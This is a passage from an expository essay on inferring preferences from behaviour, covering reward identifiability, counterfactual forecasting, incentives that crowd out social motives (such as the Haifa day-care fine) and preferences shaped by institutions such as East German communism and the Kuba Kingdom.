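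However, a share of 75.8 per cent would not prove that the reward is fixed. Suppose that m = 1 and that the value of honesty falls in proportion to the chance of promotion, from 1.39 at p = 0 to zero at p = 1. At p = 0.5, honesty is worth 0.69 and the prospect of promotion adds 0.45, which again makes 1.14. The match is exact for every p, because a fall in the value of honesty proportional to p enters the equation in the same way as a dislike of the job. Testing more values of p would therefore never distinguish the two.

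Resolving the ambiguity between m = −0.54 and m = 1 takes another kind of data, which a different choice might provide. The company could offer the better job to some employees regardless of what they reported. About 37 per cent should accept if m = −0.54 and about 73 per cent if m = 1, assuming that the noise in this choice is as large as in the other.

Cao and colleagues' second theorem covers the general case, in which two decision-makers are assumed to have the same reward function but face different transitions or have different discount factors. If the two environments differ enough, either the decision-makers' combined behaviour determines the reward function up to an added constant, which does not affect any choice, or no single reward function fits both.

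We saw that v can change without changing behaviour if the rewards change with it in a pattern that depends on the transitions. If the same pattern is possible under both sets of transitions, we cannot detect it in either record. "Enough" means that no such pattern exists, apart from those in which v changes by the same amount in every state of at least one environment. This condition gives one equation for every action in every state, and two unknowns for every state. When people have several actions with varied consequences, the equations outnumber the unknowns and the condition will normally hold.

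In practice, the size of the difference between the rules also matters. If h = 1.39 and m = −0.54, the honest share would have risen only from 71 to 72 per cent had the company cut the chance of promotion from 1 to 0.9. An error of one percentage point in measuring the new share would then change the estimate of m by about 0.55, enough to erase the estimated dislike of the job. When the chance falls to 0, the same error changes the estimate by only 0.07.

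The theorem assumes that preferences don't depend on institutions, so it can't settle whether they do. Cao and colleagues want to recover the true reward so that they can forecast behaviour in a changed environment, which is the concern behind the Lucas critique, and they assume that the same reward operates in both environments. Somebody who thinks that the promotion rule changes how much people value honesty would reject that assumption. The theorem does provide a way to test it, because the observed behaviour may not fit any single reward. But a poor fit doesn't necessarily mean that the reward changed, since the noise formula, the list of states or the assumed discount factor may be wrong instead.

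### Preferences, mistakes and beliefs

So far we have assumed that employees pursue what they want, apart from some noise, and know what will follow from each action. Dropping the first assumption makes the ambiguity much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

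An employee's honest reporting fits several explanations. She may be perfectly rational and like whatever she does, she may be perfectly irrational and always do what she likes least, or she may want nothing and simply act this way. Preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out these contrived ones if simplicity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. They do very well on that measure because each consists of the behaviour plus a line or two.

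A sensible explanation has to describe many human biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the strength of that effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible explanation is probably far from the simplest. They present this as a conjecture with informal support, and their results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, a notion nobody has defined satisfactorily.

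Observing more environments does not remove the problem either. The company example could have the opposite signs, h = −1.39 and m = 0.54, with employees who tend to choose whatever they value less. The model would still predict 80 per cent at p = 0, 71 per cent at p = 1 and 75.8 per cent in between. The reversal does not affect forecasts, but it would seriously mislead anyone trying to help the employees, because the options they seemed to prefer would be the ones they valued less.

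Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we need normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. They add that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. That seems right, and it lets us set aside the possibility that employees systematically do what they hate. More ordinary cases remain difficult. An employee who hides a delay may care little about honesty, or may have panicked. If she panicked, she may act differently once the procedure is familiar, and a forecaster who put the panic into h will be wrong about what she does under the new rules.

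Analysts more often work with a specific model of how people choose that is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate study three standard models, one in which people choose perfectly and two that add different kinds of noise, and work out which errors each can tolerate. Some errors do no damage, but even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transitions can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

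To illustrate this with the company example, suppose employees' choices imply that the better job, which they would keep for good, is worth 1 in total. If the discount factor is 0.9, the job is worth 0.1 a year, and if it is 0.95, the job is worth 0.05 a year. If the company then limits the job to five years, its total value becomes 0.41 in the first case and 0.23 in the second, so an analyst who used 0.95 when 0.9 was correct would estimate little more than half the true value. A single discount factor may also be the wrong model. Skalse and Abate cite a large literature suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that their discount rate falls as the delay grows.

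Misjudging what people believe can cause even larger errors. For example, employees may not trust the company's announcements. If they thought the chance of promotion was 60 per cent when the company promised it and 50 per cent after it withdrew the promise, the shares of 71 and 80 per cent imply m = −5.4, ten times the earlier figure, and h = 3.8.

Most analysts deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and mention a case that avoids it. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied professional tennis players' serves and could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer the players' beliefs, and they argued that players serve less well than they could because they misjudge their chances. Few institutions give people a goal this clear, so an analyst usually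 has to infer both preferences and beliefs from the same choices.

### Predictions that do not depend on the choice of reward

It may still be possible to forecast behaviour without knowing the reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, examine which forecasts are the same under every reward that fits the observed choices. Their method covers almost any change in payoffs, options or transitions, and an analyst can often check whether a forecast meets this condition using only data on the transitions.

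Adding a known amount to the reward for an action is safe. If the company keeps its promotion rule and adds a bonus worth 0.5 to honest reporting, honesty becomes worth 1.4 more than hiding, whatever h and m are, and 80 per cent of employees should report honestly. (The 0.5 is a value and not a sum of money, so the company would still have to find out what its employees think money is worth.)

Rewards that fit the same data also give the same prediction when an option is removed. Suppose employees could also pass the report to a colleague, and that 60 per cent report honestly, 20 per cent hide the delay and 20 per cent pass it on. If the company forbids passing it on, every reward that fits these choices predicts an honest share of 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. This prediction depends on the logit formula, however. If employees pass reports on mainly as a way of hiding delays, most of those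 employees will switch to hiding, and the honest share will be lower than 75 per cent.

Forecasts of behaviour after a change in transitions are generally not safe, including the one the company needed when it ended the promotions. The same is true of most forecasts of how one group would behave with another group's payoffs, and of many forecasts of behaviour after a percentage change in a payoff.

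Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a model of firms entering and leaving a market to show the danger of simulating a policy defined as a percentage of an estimated cost. To get a single answer, the analyst has to fix one of three values: the yearly running costs, the cost of entry or the scrap value, which is what an owner recovers on closing. Setting running costs to zero makes the business look very profitable, so the estimated entry costs must be high to explain why more firms don't enter, and the estimated scrap values must be high to explain why any leave. A subsidy that pays a given percentage of entry costs then looks much bigger than it is, and the predicted numbers of firms entering and leaving are too high. Setting scrap values to zero instead can make the predicted effect go in the wrong direction.

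Their other application uses real data on American farmland, whose owners decide whether to plant crops and face costs when they change the use of a field. An earlier study by Scott had set some of those costs to zero for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices, which they treated as a measure of the value of owning a field. These prices supply the missing v in Cao and colleagues' formula, and once v is known, only one reward fits. The new estimates led them to reject Scott's assumption that those costs were zero.

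For one forecast, this made no difference. Both versions of the model gave the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they disagreed about a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause, and one version predicted a response in the opposite direction to the other. A single model, fitted to a single record, can thus be reliable for one policy and useless for another. (The prices help only if one accepts some further assumptions about land markets, and employees can't sell their promotions.)

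Assumptions about the form of the reward can give more forecasts a single answer. Kalouptsidi and colleagues examined published forecasts in which market conditions become more volatile or change in their long-run average, and found that most have a single answer under the formulas those studies assumed. This is somewhat reassuring if the formulas are right. Forecasts of welfare, meaning how much better or worse off people will be, require more. The forecast of behaviour must have a single answer, and even that is not always enough.

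When different sets of rewards fit the data but give different forecasts, an analyst can report the range of those forecasts. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, show how to compute the ends of that range. In the company example, suppose we assume only that employees don't dislike honesty or promotion, so neither h nor m is negative. Then h lies between 0 and 0.9, and between 50 and 71 per cent of employees should report honestly after the promotions end. That range is wide, but it excludes the 80 per cent in our example. Anyone who observed 80 per cent would have to conclude that employees dislike promotion, that their values changed with the rule, or that the model of how they choose is wrong.

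Even the safe forecasts depend on the assumption that a change in the rules leaves people's other payoffs unchanged. Under every reward function that fits the data, the bonus should raise honest reporting to 80 per cent, but only if it does not reduce the value people already place on honesty. Economists call this assumption separability, and researchers cannot test it with reports made before the bonus.

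## Incentives that change motives

To test separability, we need to know what people do with and without the incentive, and how far the incentive would have moved someone with no other motive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed the economic experiments that allow some test of this kind. They use "social preferences" to mean motives such as altruism, reciprocity, moral commitments and pleasure in helping, which lead people to help others more than their own material interest would.

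Under separability, a person's social preferences add as much to her behaviour with a subsidy as without it, so her response to the subsidy does not depend on how strong those preferences are. If separability fails, an incentive may weaken social preferences (crowding out), as the promotion rule may have done with honesty in the company example, or strengthen them (crowding in).

### The presence of an incentive and its size

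A small payment for giving to charity may change how giving feels, and doubling the payment may or may not change it further. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore distinguish categorical crowding, which depends on whether there is any incentive at all, from marginal crowding, which depends on how large it is. In their model, the strength of a person's social preferences is

v = λ0 (1 + λc·[s above 0] + λm·s)

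where s is the incentive and λ0 is the strength of the social preferences when there is none. The bracket equals 1 if there is an incentive and 0 if there isn't. Categorical crowding is λc and marginal crowding is λm. Both are zero under separability, and negative values mean crowding out.

Suppose a villager contributes to the upkeep of a shared well. Self-interest adds one unit to her contribution for each unit of incentive, and her social preferences have λ0 = 5, λc = −0.4 and λm = −0.06. Her contribution is then

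s + 5 − 2·[s above 0] − 0.3s

She contributes 5 with no incentive, 3.7 when s = 1 and 6.5 when s = 5. An analyst who fitted a model at s = 0 and assumed separability would predict 6 when s = 1 and 10 when s = 5.

In this example, any incentive below about 2.9 lowers her contribution. The incentive of 5 raises it from 5 to 6.5, but her social preferences now add only 1.5 units instead of 5. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes say that people reading experiments often mistake a rise like this for evidence that social preferences were unaffected. The right comparison is with the 10 units she would have given under separability, not the 5 she gave before.

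If we had only data collected under incentives, we would make the opposite error and underestimate what she gives without them. A straight line through 3.7 at s = 1 and 6.5 at s = 5 predicts a contribution of 3 with no incentive, but she gives 5.

The effect also depends on how generous people already are. A villager with λ0 = 10 would give 10 without the subsidy and 8 with s = 5, while one with no social preferences would go from 0 to 5. The same subsidy could therefore raise contributions in one village and lower them in another, even if λc and λm were the same in both.

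Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both kinds of crowding from an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008), in which 192 German students contributed to a common fund. Some of the students could win a bonus for giving the most. A purely selfish player would have given 25 units with no bonus, 30 with a low one and 50 with a high one. The students gave 37, 38 and 53 on average. If the 12 units they gave beyond the selfish amount without a bonus had carried over, they would have given 42 with the low bonus and 62 with the high one.

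Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of a bonus reduced the students' generosity by 21 per cent, and that each unit of bonus had 26 per cent less effect than it would have had under separability. The first estimate is fragile because it comes from a gap of only 2.5 units and assumes that contributions rise linearly with the bonus.

### Does the change outlast the incentive?

When an incentive changes people's motives, the change may end with the incentive or outlast it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the difference with their own moves to Italy, where they eat much more pasta than they did at home. If they go back to potatoes or arepas when they return, their taste for pasta was state-dependent, meaning that it depended on being in Italy. If they keep eating pasta, the preference is endogenous, meaning that they acquired a new taste by living in Italy.

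A state-dependent preference can change as soon as someone introduces an incentive, because people treat the incentive as a clue to the situation. They may infer that the person who set it is greedy or distrustful, or that self-interest is acceptable here. The incentive may also make them feel controlled. Endogenous preferences change more slowly, as people learn from those around them. For instance, if everyone who helps gets paid, onlookers may assume the helpers did it for the money, conclude that few people are public-spirited, and become less public-spirited themselves.

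Researchers can remove the incentive to help distinguish state-dependent from endogenous preferences. If the villager's contribution returns to 5, the change was state-dependent, and the model fitted before the subsidy is useful again. If she still gives less than she did before the subsidy, the change in her preferences may be longer-lasting. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat persistence as only consistent with endogenous preferences, because it usually has other possible explanations. A short experiment is also unlikely to capture learning that takes years.

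### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) is one of the best-known studies of an incentive that backfired. For 20 weeks, the researchers counted how many parents came late each week to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the contract did not say what would happen if parents came later. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of more than ten minutes. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres withdrew the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

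Average number of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, Bowles suggests that the fine undermined parents' sense of obligation to the teachers and led them to think of lateness as something they could buy, though he allows that other interpretations are possible. Gneezy and Rustichini describe a similar explanation based on social norms, in which people accept free help with restraint but buy as much as they like of a service that has a price.

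This explains why lateness rose but not why it stayed high once the extra care was free again. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm to explain that: "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts may not look ideal.

Their other explanation is that the fine changed parents' beliefs but not their preferences. Before the fine, parents could not be sure what a manager would do if they were late too often; she might even exclude the child. When she introduced a small fine, they had reason to think this was the worst that could happen.

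Gneezy and Rustichini model this explanation by assuming that some managers can expel a child while others can only impose a fine, and that parents don't know which kind they have. Parents therefore keep their lateness just low enough that neither kind would act. Once a manager imposes a fine, they infer that she can do no more than that, and they come late as often as suits them. Withdrawing the fine gives them no reason to think she has become stricter, so they keep coming late.

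The weekly figures seem to fit this account slightly better. In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late pick-ups, fewer than before the fine. The average rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents were gradually testing how the centres would react. If the notice had changed the meaning of lateness immediately, we might expect a more sudden jump, although a new norm could also take a few weeks to spread. They conclude that their data cannot refute either explanation.

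We cannot infer that parents had acquired new preferences just because lateness persisted after the fine. Observing the same families at a different centre would help. Parents who had merely learned that one manager was lenient would probably be careful again with a new one, but parents who had come to see lateness as something to buy would not.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. Lateness again rose under a 10-shekel fine, and further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had been late most often before the fine, which we would not expect if the fine mainly freed the most conscientious parents from guilt. However, families who are often late may also have the most to gain from cheap extra care.

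A survey version of the study had the opposite result. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Respondents anticipated less lateness when there was a fine, and the researchers did not see the shift in moral attitudes that the norm explanation requires. I am wary of treating this as a failed replication of the field result, because people who imagine a fine can't spend several weeks finding out how a real manager reacts.

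### Fines for using a shared resource

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also describe an experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) with 112 people from forest areas of Colombia. In a game, each participant decided how much to take from a shared resource. Taking more benefited the person who took it but left the group worse off. In one version the players could talk to one another, and in another they faced a small chance of an inspection and a fine.

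The fine led people to sacrifice less of their own gain for the group than they did under the other conditions, and it did not reduce overuse in the longer run. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think the weakly enforced fine led players to stop treating the decision as a moral one. Players' beliefs about one another may also have mattered, since someone who is willing to hold back when others do may stop once she expects them to be selfish.

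But in a later experiment with 265 rural Colombians, Cardenas (2004) found that a fine strengthened social preferences. With no fine, villagers took 44 per cent less than would have maximised their own earnings. With a small fine, they took 55 per cent less than a selfish person would have under the same fine. By this measure, the fine made their social preferences a quarter stronger.

Increasing the fine had almost no further effect. Cardenas interprets this to mean that the fine influenced the villagers mainly by alerting them that their choices affected everyone. But the fine came with an announcement of how much people should take for the good of the group, and the announcement may have caused some of the change in their behaviour.

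### How common is crowding out?

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's review covers fifty studies, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. They found crowding out more often than crowding in, which appears in about 31 per cent of the studies. In about half, crowding out may have occurred because the incentive suggested that selfish behaviour was appropriate. In 18 per cent, the evidence was consistent with people learning new preferences. (These categories overlap, and few of the experiments were designed to separate them.)

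The percentages do not measure how often incentives weaken motives in everyday life. Nearly all the experiments involved sharing or cooperation, where social preferences matter and incentives can crowd them out. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that we can learn little from such experiments about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) tested separability more directly in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, with 2,058 people in rural Senegal. Each participant decided how much real money to donate to a public good, once with a private reward for donating and once without, in random order. The reward grew with the donation only up to a threshold, so under separability it should not have affected people who would have given more than the threshold anyway. But these people gave 13 per cent less when there was a reward.

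People selected because they gave a lot in one game will tend to give less in another just by chance. Lancker and colleagues reply that chance would have the same effect in either order, whereas the fall was especially large when the game without the reward came first. When the game with the reward came first, they found no strong difference between the two games, and they infer that the reward's effect mostly disappears once the reward ends. That inference seems weaker to me, because there would also have been little difference if the reward had reduced giving in the first game and people had then continued to give less.

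In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort* (2026), Steward, Macis and colleagues asked 31 people whether they would accept an electric shock in return for a donation to charity, with or without payment for themselves. Across 6,492 choices, larger donations and larger payments both made people more willing to accept, but payment reduced the effect of increasing the donation.

This alone does not show that payment weakened anyone's concern for the charity. In the logit formula from the commuter example, a motive worth 1 raises acceptance from 50 to 73 per cent, but a second motive worth 1 raises it only from 73 to 88, even though neither affects the other. Steward and colleagues' other finding is harder to explain this way. When payments were zero or low, people were generally less willing to accept a shock in the paid part of the experiment than in the unpaid part, as we would expect from categorical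 crowding out.

### After payments stop

Much of the recent evidence on persistence comes from payments for ecosystem services, programmes that pay people to conserve forests or other natural resources. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 real resource users made 44,540 decisions. On average, payments increased conservation, and after they ended people did not conserve less than they would have without the payments.

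The meta-analysis found no lasting damage, which is good news for conservation programmes. This does not contradict the Senegalese result, because Lancker and colleagues tested whether motives weaken while the reward is available. Payments can increase conservation overall and still crowd out some of people's motivation, as in the example of the villager who gives 6.5 instead of 10.

The experiments in the meta-analysis were mostly short, and its authors question how well the findings apply elsewhere. Some longer-term evidence comes from real programmes. In Uganda, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues found no crowding out of pro-environmental behaviour (*Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*), and Lancker and colleagues note that the payments had ended six years earlier. Steimanis and several co-authors likewise found no crowding out of motivations or donations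 among people dropped from a running programme in Colombia. However, Lancker and colleagues also cite studies in which crowding out did persist, including the Haifa study.

### When to expect each result

Crowding out is more likely when people already do a lot without being paid. In Senegal it was strongest among the most generous donors, and also among richer and better-educated people, who may have given more to begin with. Similarly, payments in the conservation experiments had the most effect on people who had conserved least, according to Monash University's *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, a summary of the meta-analysis.

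If crowding out is mainly categorical, any incentive weakens the motive, while the gain from self-interest grows with the size of the incentive. Small incentives are then riskier than large ones. Heyman and Ariely (2004) asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made them less willing than no payment, but a moderate one made them more willing. Gneezy and Rustichini also expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness at the day-care centres.

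The effect of an incentive also depends on what people infer from it about whoever imposed it. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) had German students play a game in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Some investors could threaten to fine the trustee for returning too little. Trustees returned less to investors who made the threat, and more to those who could have made it but chose not to. Investors who chose not to make the threat earned 50 per cent more than those who made it.

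But distrust can't be the whole explanation. Houser and colleagues (2008) found that fines reduced how much people returned even when the investor had not chosen them, if the investor asked for a lot relative to the size of the fine. They suggest that people treated the fine as the price of behaving selfishly, and so as an excuse for it.

Incentives seem more likely to strengthen social preferences when they express a shared standard. Fines sometimes have this effect when members of a group pay out of their own earnings to impose them on those who don't contribute. It may also help if people can still show that they are acting for others. Mellström and Johannesson (2008) found that offering Swedish students money to become blood donors reduced the share of women willing to do so from 52 to 30 per cent, but had no effect on men. The reduction disappeared when the students could give the money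 to charity.

These conditions matter even for an ordinary road charge. Most commuters probably have no moral reason to prefer the motorway, so a motorway toll may have little moral motivation to crowd out. But if the council charged for the town road, some people who had avoided it because it runs past a school might feel that paying entitled them to use it. A model fitted to trips they made before the charge would count their concern about the school as part of a fixed dislike of the road, and would predict too little traffic there after the charge.

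## Preferences formed by living under an institution

The parents in Haifa lived with their fine for twelve weeks. Most people live with the same labour market, school system and inheritance rules for decades, so they have much longer to acquire new preferences. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) surveyed what economists, anthropologists and psychologists knew about how institutions shape preferences. Bowles uses "preferences" for any lasting attribute of a person, such as a taste, habit, value or moral commitment, that accounts for what she does, together with her beliefs and abilities.

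An institution can change behaviour by rewarding some actions and punishing others, so Bowles counts preferences as changed only if the new preferences also explain what people do outside that institution. A clerk may obey her manager only to keep her job. If she also comes to value obedience in her children, the job has probably changed her preferences.

### Bowles's five routes

Bowles describes five ways an institution can affect preferences, one of which is by changing how people understand a choice. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues (1994), people decided how much of a sum of money to offer a stranger. They offered less when the researchers described the division as an exchange and let whoever did well in a quiz make the offer. André and Platteau found that custom in Rwanda obliges owners to share inherited land, but not land they have bought, with relatives who have too little.

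Bowles thinks that markets in this case bring out a selfish response that people already had, which makes the change state-dependent. It would be endogenous if people kept acting this way out of habit after the market was gone, but he knew of no evidence that they do.

Rewards can also change preferences, since payment can crowd out the wish to do something for its own sake. Upton (1974) studied 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among those who had shown strong motivation by giving blood before, the ones he offered money were substantially less likely to donate.

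Institutions also affect norms by determining whom people deal with and how often. A reputation for honesty is worth more among people who will meet again. In Thailand, wholesale rice buyers can check quality on the spot, and they trade impersonally. Nobody can judge the quality of raw rubber at the point of sale, so rubber traders rely on personal relationships and trust. Kollock (1994) found the same contrast in the laboratory, where trading partners came to trust one another only when a contract could not guarantee quality. Bowles conjectures from this that markets close to the textbook ideal give people little reason to become trustworthy.

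The fourth route is through the tasks people do. Kohn and his collaborators surveyed male employees in Japan, the United States and Poland. Men who could decide how to do their work also valued self-direction more in raising children and in their leisure. Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs, and found that those whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

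Finally, institutions affect what one generation passes on to the next. Barry, Child and Bacon (1959) compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that a society's economy alone predicted with considerable accuracy whether adults raised children to be compliant or assertive. Hunter-gatherers tend to encourage independence, while more stratified farming societies tend to encourage obedience.

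People also copy whatever is common around them. Bowles has a simple model of how this interacts with self-interest. There are two traits, x and y, and a share p of the population has x. A trait spreads if it pays better than the other or if it is already common, and the shares stop changing when

ασ(p − k)/(1 − α) = by − bx

Here bx and by are the payoffs to the two traits, σ is the strength of the pull towards the common trait, and α is the weight of that pull relative to payoffs. When x has a share of k, conformity favours neither trait.

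For example, suppose x is a willingness to work unpaid on a village's roads and irrigation. Let α = 0.5, σ = 1 and k = 0.5, so the left side of the equation is p − 0.5. Suppose also that people who don't contribute do better by 2p − 1.2, an advantage that grows as more of their neighbours contribute. The equation then gives p = 0.7. Seventy per cent of villagers contribute because contributing is common, even though it leaves them 0.2 worse off than those who don't.

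Now a distant mine starts hiring, and the time spent on village projects costs more in lost wages. If this adds 0.3 to the advantage of not contributing, the share of contributors falls to 40 per cent. Without conformity, the same change would have lowered it only from 60 per cent to 45. Conformity can therefore keep a costly trait common for a long time and then make its decline steeper. (Mallon's history of the Peruvian highlands describes a decline of this kind. Men who left for the mines turned the labour they owed their villages into cash payments, and eventually nobody could enforce either.)

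Bowles wrote that few of the five effects had enough evidence to convince a confirmed sceptic, and that nobody knew how long an acquired trait lasts after people leave the environment that produced it.

### What a causal claim needs

Edgerton (1971) compared several tribes and found that herders tend to value independence more than farmers do. Herding may make people independent, or independent people may prefer to herd. To conclude that a way of life or an institution produced a preference, we need to compare people who are otherwise alike and who came under different institutions for some reason other than what they already wanted. We also need to measure what they want separately from what they expect to happen.

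Edgerton's result holds when people are compared by how well their land suits herding instead of by what they do, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation. Dry land may still affect people in other ways. Kohn's group followed employees over time and found that men's personalities influenced which jobs they had, but that jobs also influenced personality.

The hardest part of inferring preferences from behaviour is often separating what people want from what they expect. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, who can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. A proposer who offers half may care about fairness, or may be selfish and expect the other player to refuse anything less.

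### Fifteen small-scale societies

Most players of the ultimatum game have been university students. In industrial countries they offer 40 to 45 per cent of the stake on average, and this hardly varies between countries. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found much lower offers among the Machiguenga, who practise slash-and-burn farming in the Peruvian Amazon. Twelve field researchers then took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) gave the first results, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a fuller account.

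In all, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Mean offers ranged from 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga offered 26 per cent on average. To explain the differences, the researchers ranked the societies by how much people use markets and by how much their livelihoods depend on cooperating with people outside the family. Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure.

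In the 2001 report, the two rankings together explained 68 per cent of the variance in mean offers between societies. The 2005 report combined market use, settlement size and political complexity into a single index, and the share of variance explained fell to 47 per cent. In the 2005 analysis, the predicted offer rises by about 10 percentage points from the least market-integrated society to the most. Since the two measures are almost uncorrelated, the published coefficients imply that market integration alone would explain roughly a quarter of the variance.

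This is the opposite of what we would expect if markets made people selfish, but the study can't show that markets make people fair. The rankings were subjective, because the field researchers produced them by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. Henrich and colleagues also say they can't tell which way the causation runs. Markets may develop more easily in societies whose members already deal fairly with strangers.

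The results within societies also fit the market explanation poorly. People who did more wage labour did not generally offer more than their neighbours. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, offers varied by village, but not with the village's distance from the market town. If trading itself made people fairer, the people who trade most should be the fairest. A norm that everyone in a society copies would fit the data better, as would a third factor that promotes both markets and fairness.

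Fear of refusal explains only part of what people gave. In three societies, the researchers also ran the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. Mean offers were 31 per cent among the Orma of Kenya, 20 per cent among the Hadza of Tanzania and 32 per cent among the Tsimane. These were between 60 and 86 per cent of what each group offered in the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game in Ecuador, Achuar proposers offered 43 per cent and Quichua proposers 25 per cent, even though players from the two groups were paired at random and so faced the same risk of refusal. The two groups may still have judged that risk differently, and there were only about fifteen proposers in each.

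Players often seemed to treat the game as something familiar. When the Orma played another game, in which players contribute to a common fund, they immediately compared it to the *harambee*, a village collection for a school or a road, and gave generously. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, and players there often refused offers of more than half. Perhaps the offers reflect which everyday norm the game brought to mind as much as how generous people are in general.

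Henrich has since argued, in an essay for the website Evonomics, that the games measure norms for brief cash dealings, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. He interprets low offers in small-scale societies as people favouring their own families and networks over strangers. If he is right, a preference model fitted to Machiguenga offers would badly underestimate what the same people do for their relatives.

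### East and West Germany

The division of Germany comes closer to an experiment. From the end of the Second World War until reunification in 1990, a Communist state controlled much of economic life in the East, while West Germans lived in a market economy. The two had been one country before the war, and the victorious powers drew the border, so nobody started out in the East because they had chosen communism.

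In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to compare East and West Germans' views after reunification on whether the state or private parties should be responsible for people's financial security in situations such as illness, unemployment and old age. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did. The difference remained after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for economic incentives, such as the greater benefit that poorer people get from redistribution. It was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

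Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln note that 45 years of dictatorship might instead have turned people strongly against everything it stood for (quoted in Econlib, 2005).

The gap between East and West Germans' support for redistribution was narrowing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) calculated in a working paper that it would close in one to two generations. It may take longer. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, 2023) found that East Germans still favoured redistribution more than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed considerably. Answers from people born after reunification suggested that parents were passing their preferences on to their children.

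A purely state-dependent preference would have ended with the regime, so this is some of the best evidence that living under an institution forms preferences that outlast it. But the two regions may have differed before 1945. Large numbers of people also left the East before its government closed the border in 1961, and those who most disliked state control were probably the most likely to leave. Their departure would have made the remaining population more favourable to the state without changing anyone's views. It could even explain why the gap is largest among older people, since only they were old enough to have decided whether to leave.

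The answers may also partly reflect beliefs rather than preferences. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a digest of the study, mentions indoctrination, such as school lessons on the virtues of communism, as a possible cause. Such lessons could change people's values, but also their beliefs about how markets treat the sick and the old. Experience of good private insurance might weaken those beliefs without weakening a conviction that the state owes people security.

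### The Kuba Kingdom

East Germans came to want what their institutions had provided. In Central Africa, a strong state seems to have had a less obvious effect. King Shyaam founded the Kuba Kingdom in the early seventeenth century, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. It had courts with juries, a police force, an army, taxes and an unwritten constitution, while the villages and chieftaincies around it had much less developed institutions. One might expect generations under courts and police to have taught the Kuba to follow rules.

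*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) compared people from the Kuba kingdom with people from just outside it. The Kuba had weaker norms of rule-following and were more inclined to cheat for money. All the participants lived in the city of Kananga, so they were under the same institutions at the time of the study. In one game, each participant privately rolled a die that determined where the money was supposed to go. The researchers could not catch any individual cheating, but they could estimate how much a group had cheated from how far its members did better than chance.

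Lowes and colleagues suggest that parents put effort into teaching children to behave well partly because nobody else will make the children do so. Where courts and police enforce good behaviour, parents can teach it less, and their children grow up with weaker norms. Kuba parents did say that it was less important to teach children values related to following rules. Cato Institute's *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, a brief on the study, compares this to how incentives can crowd out motives, though here the effect would build over generations.

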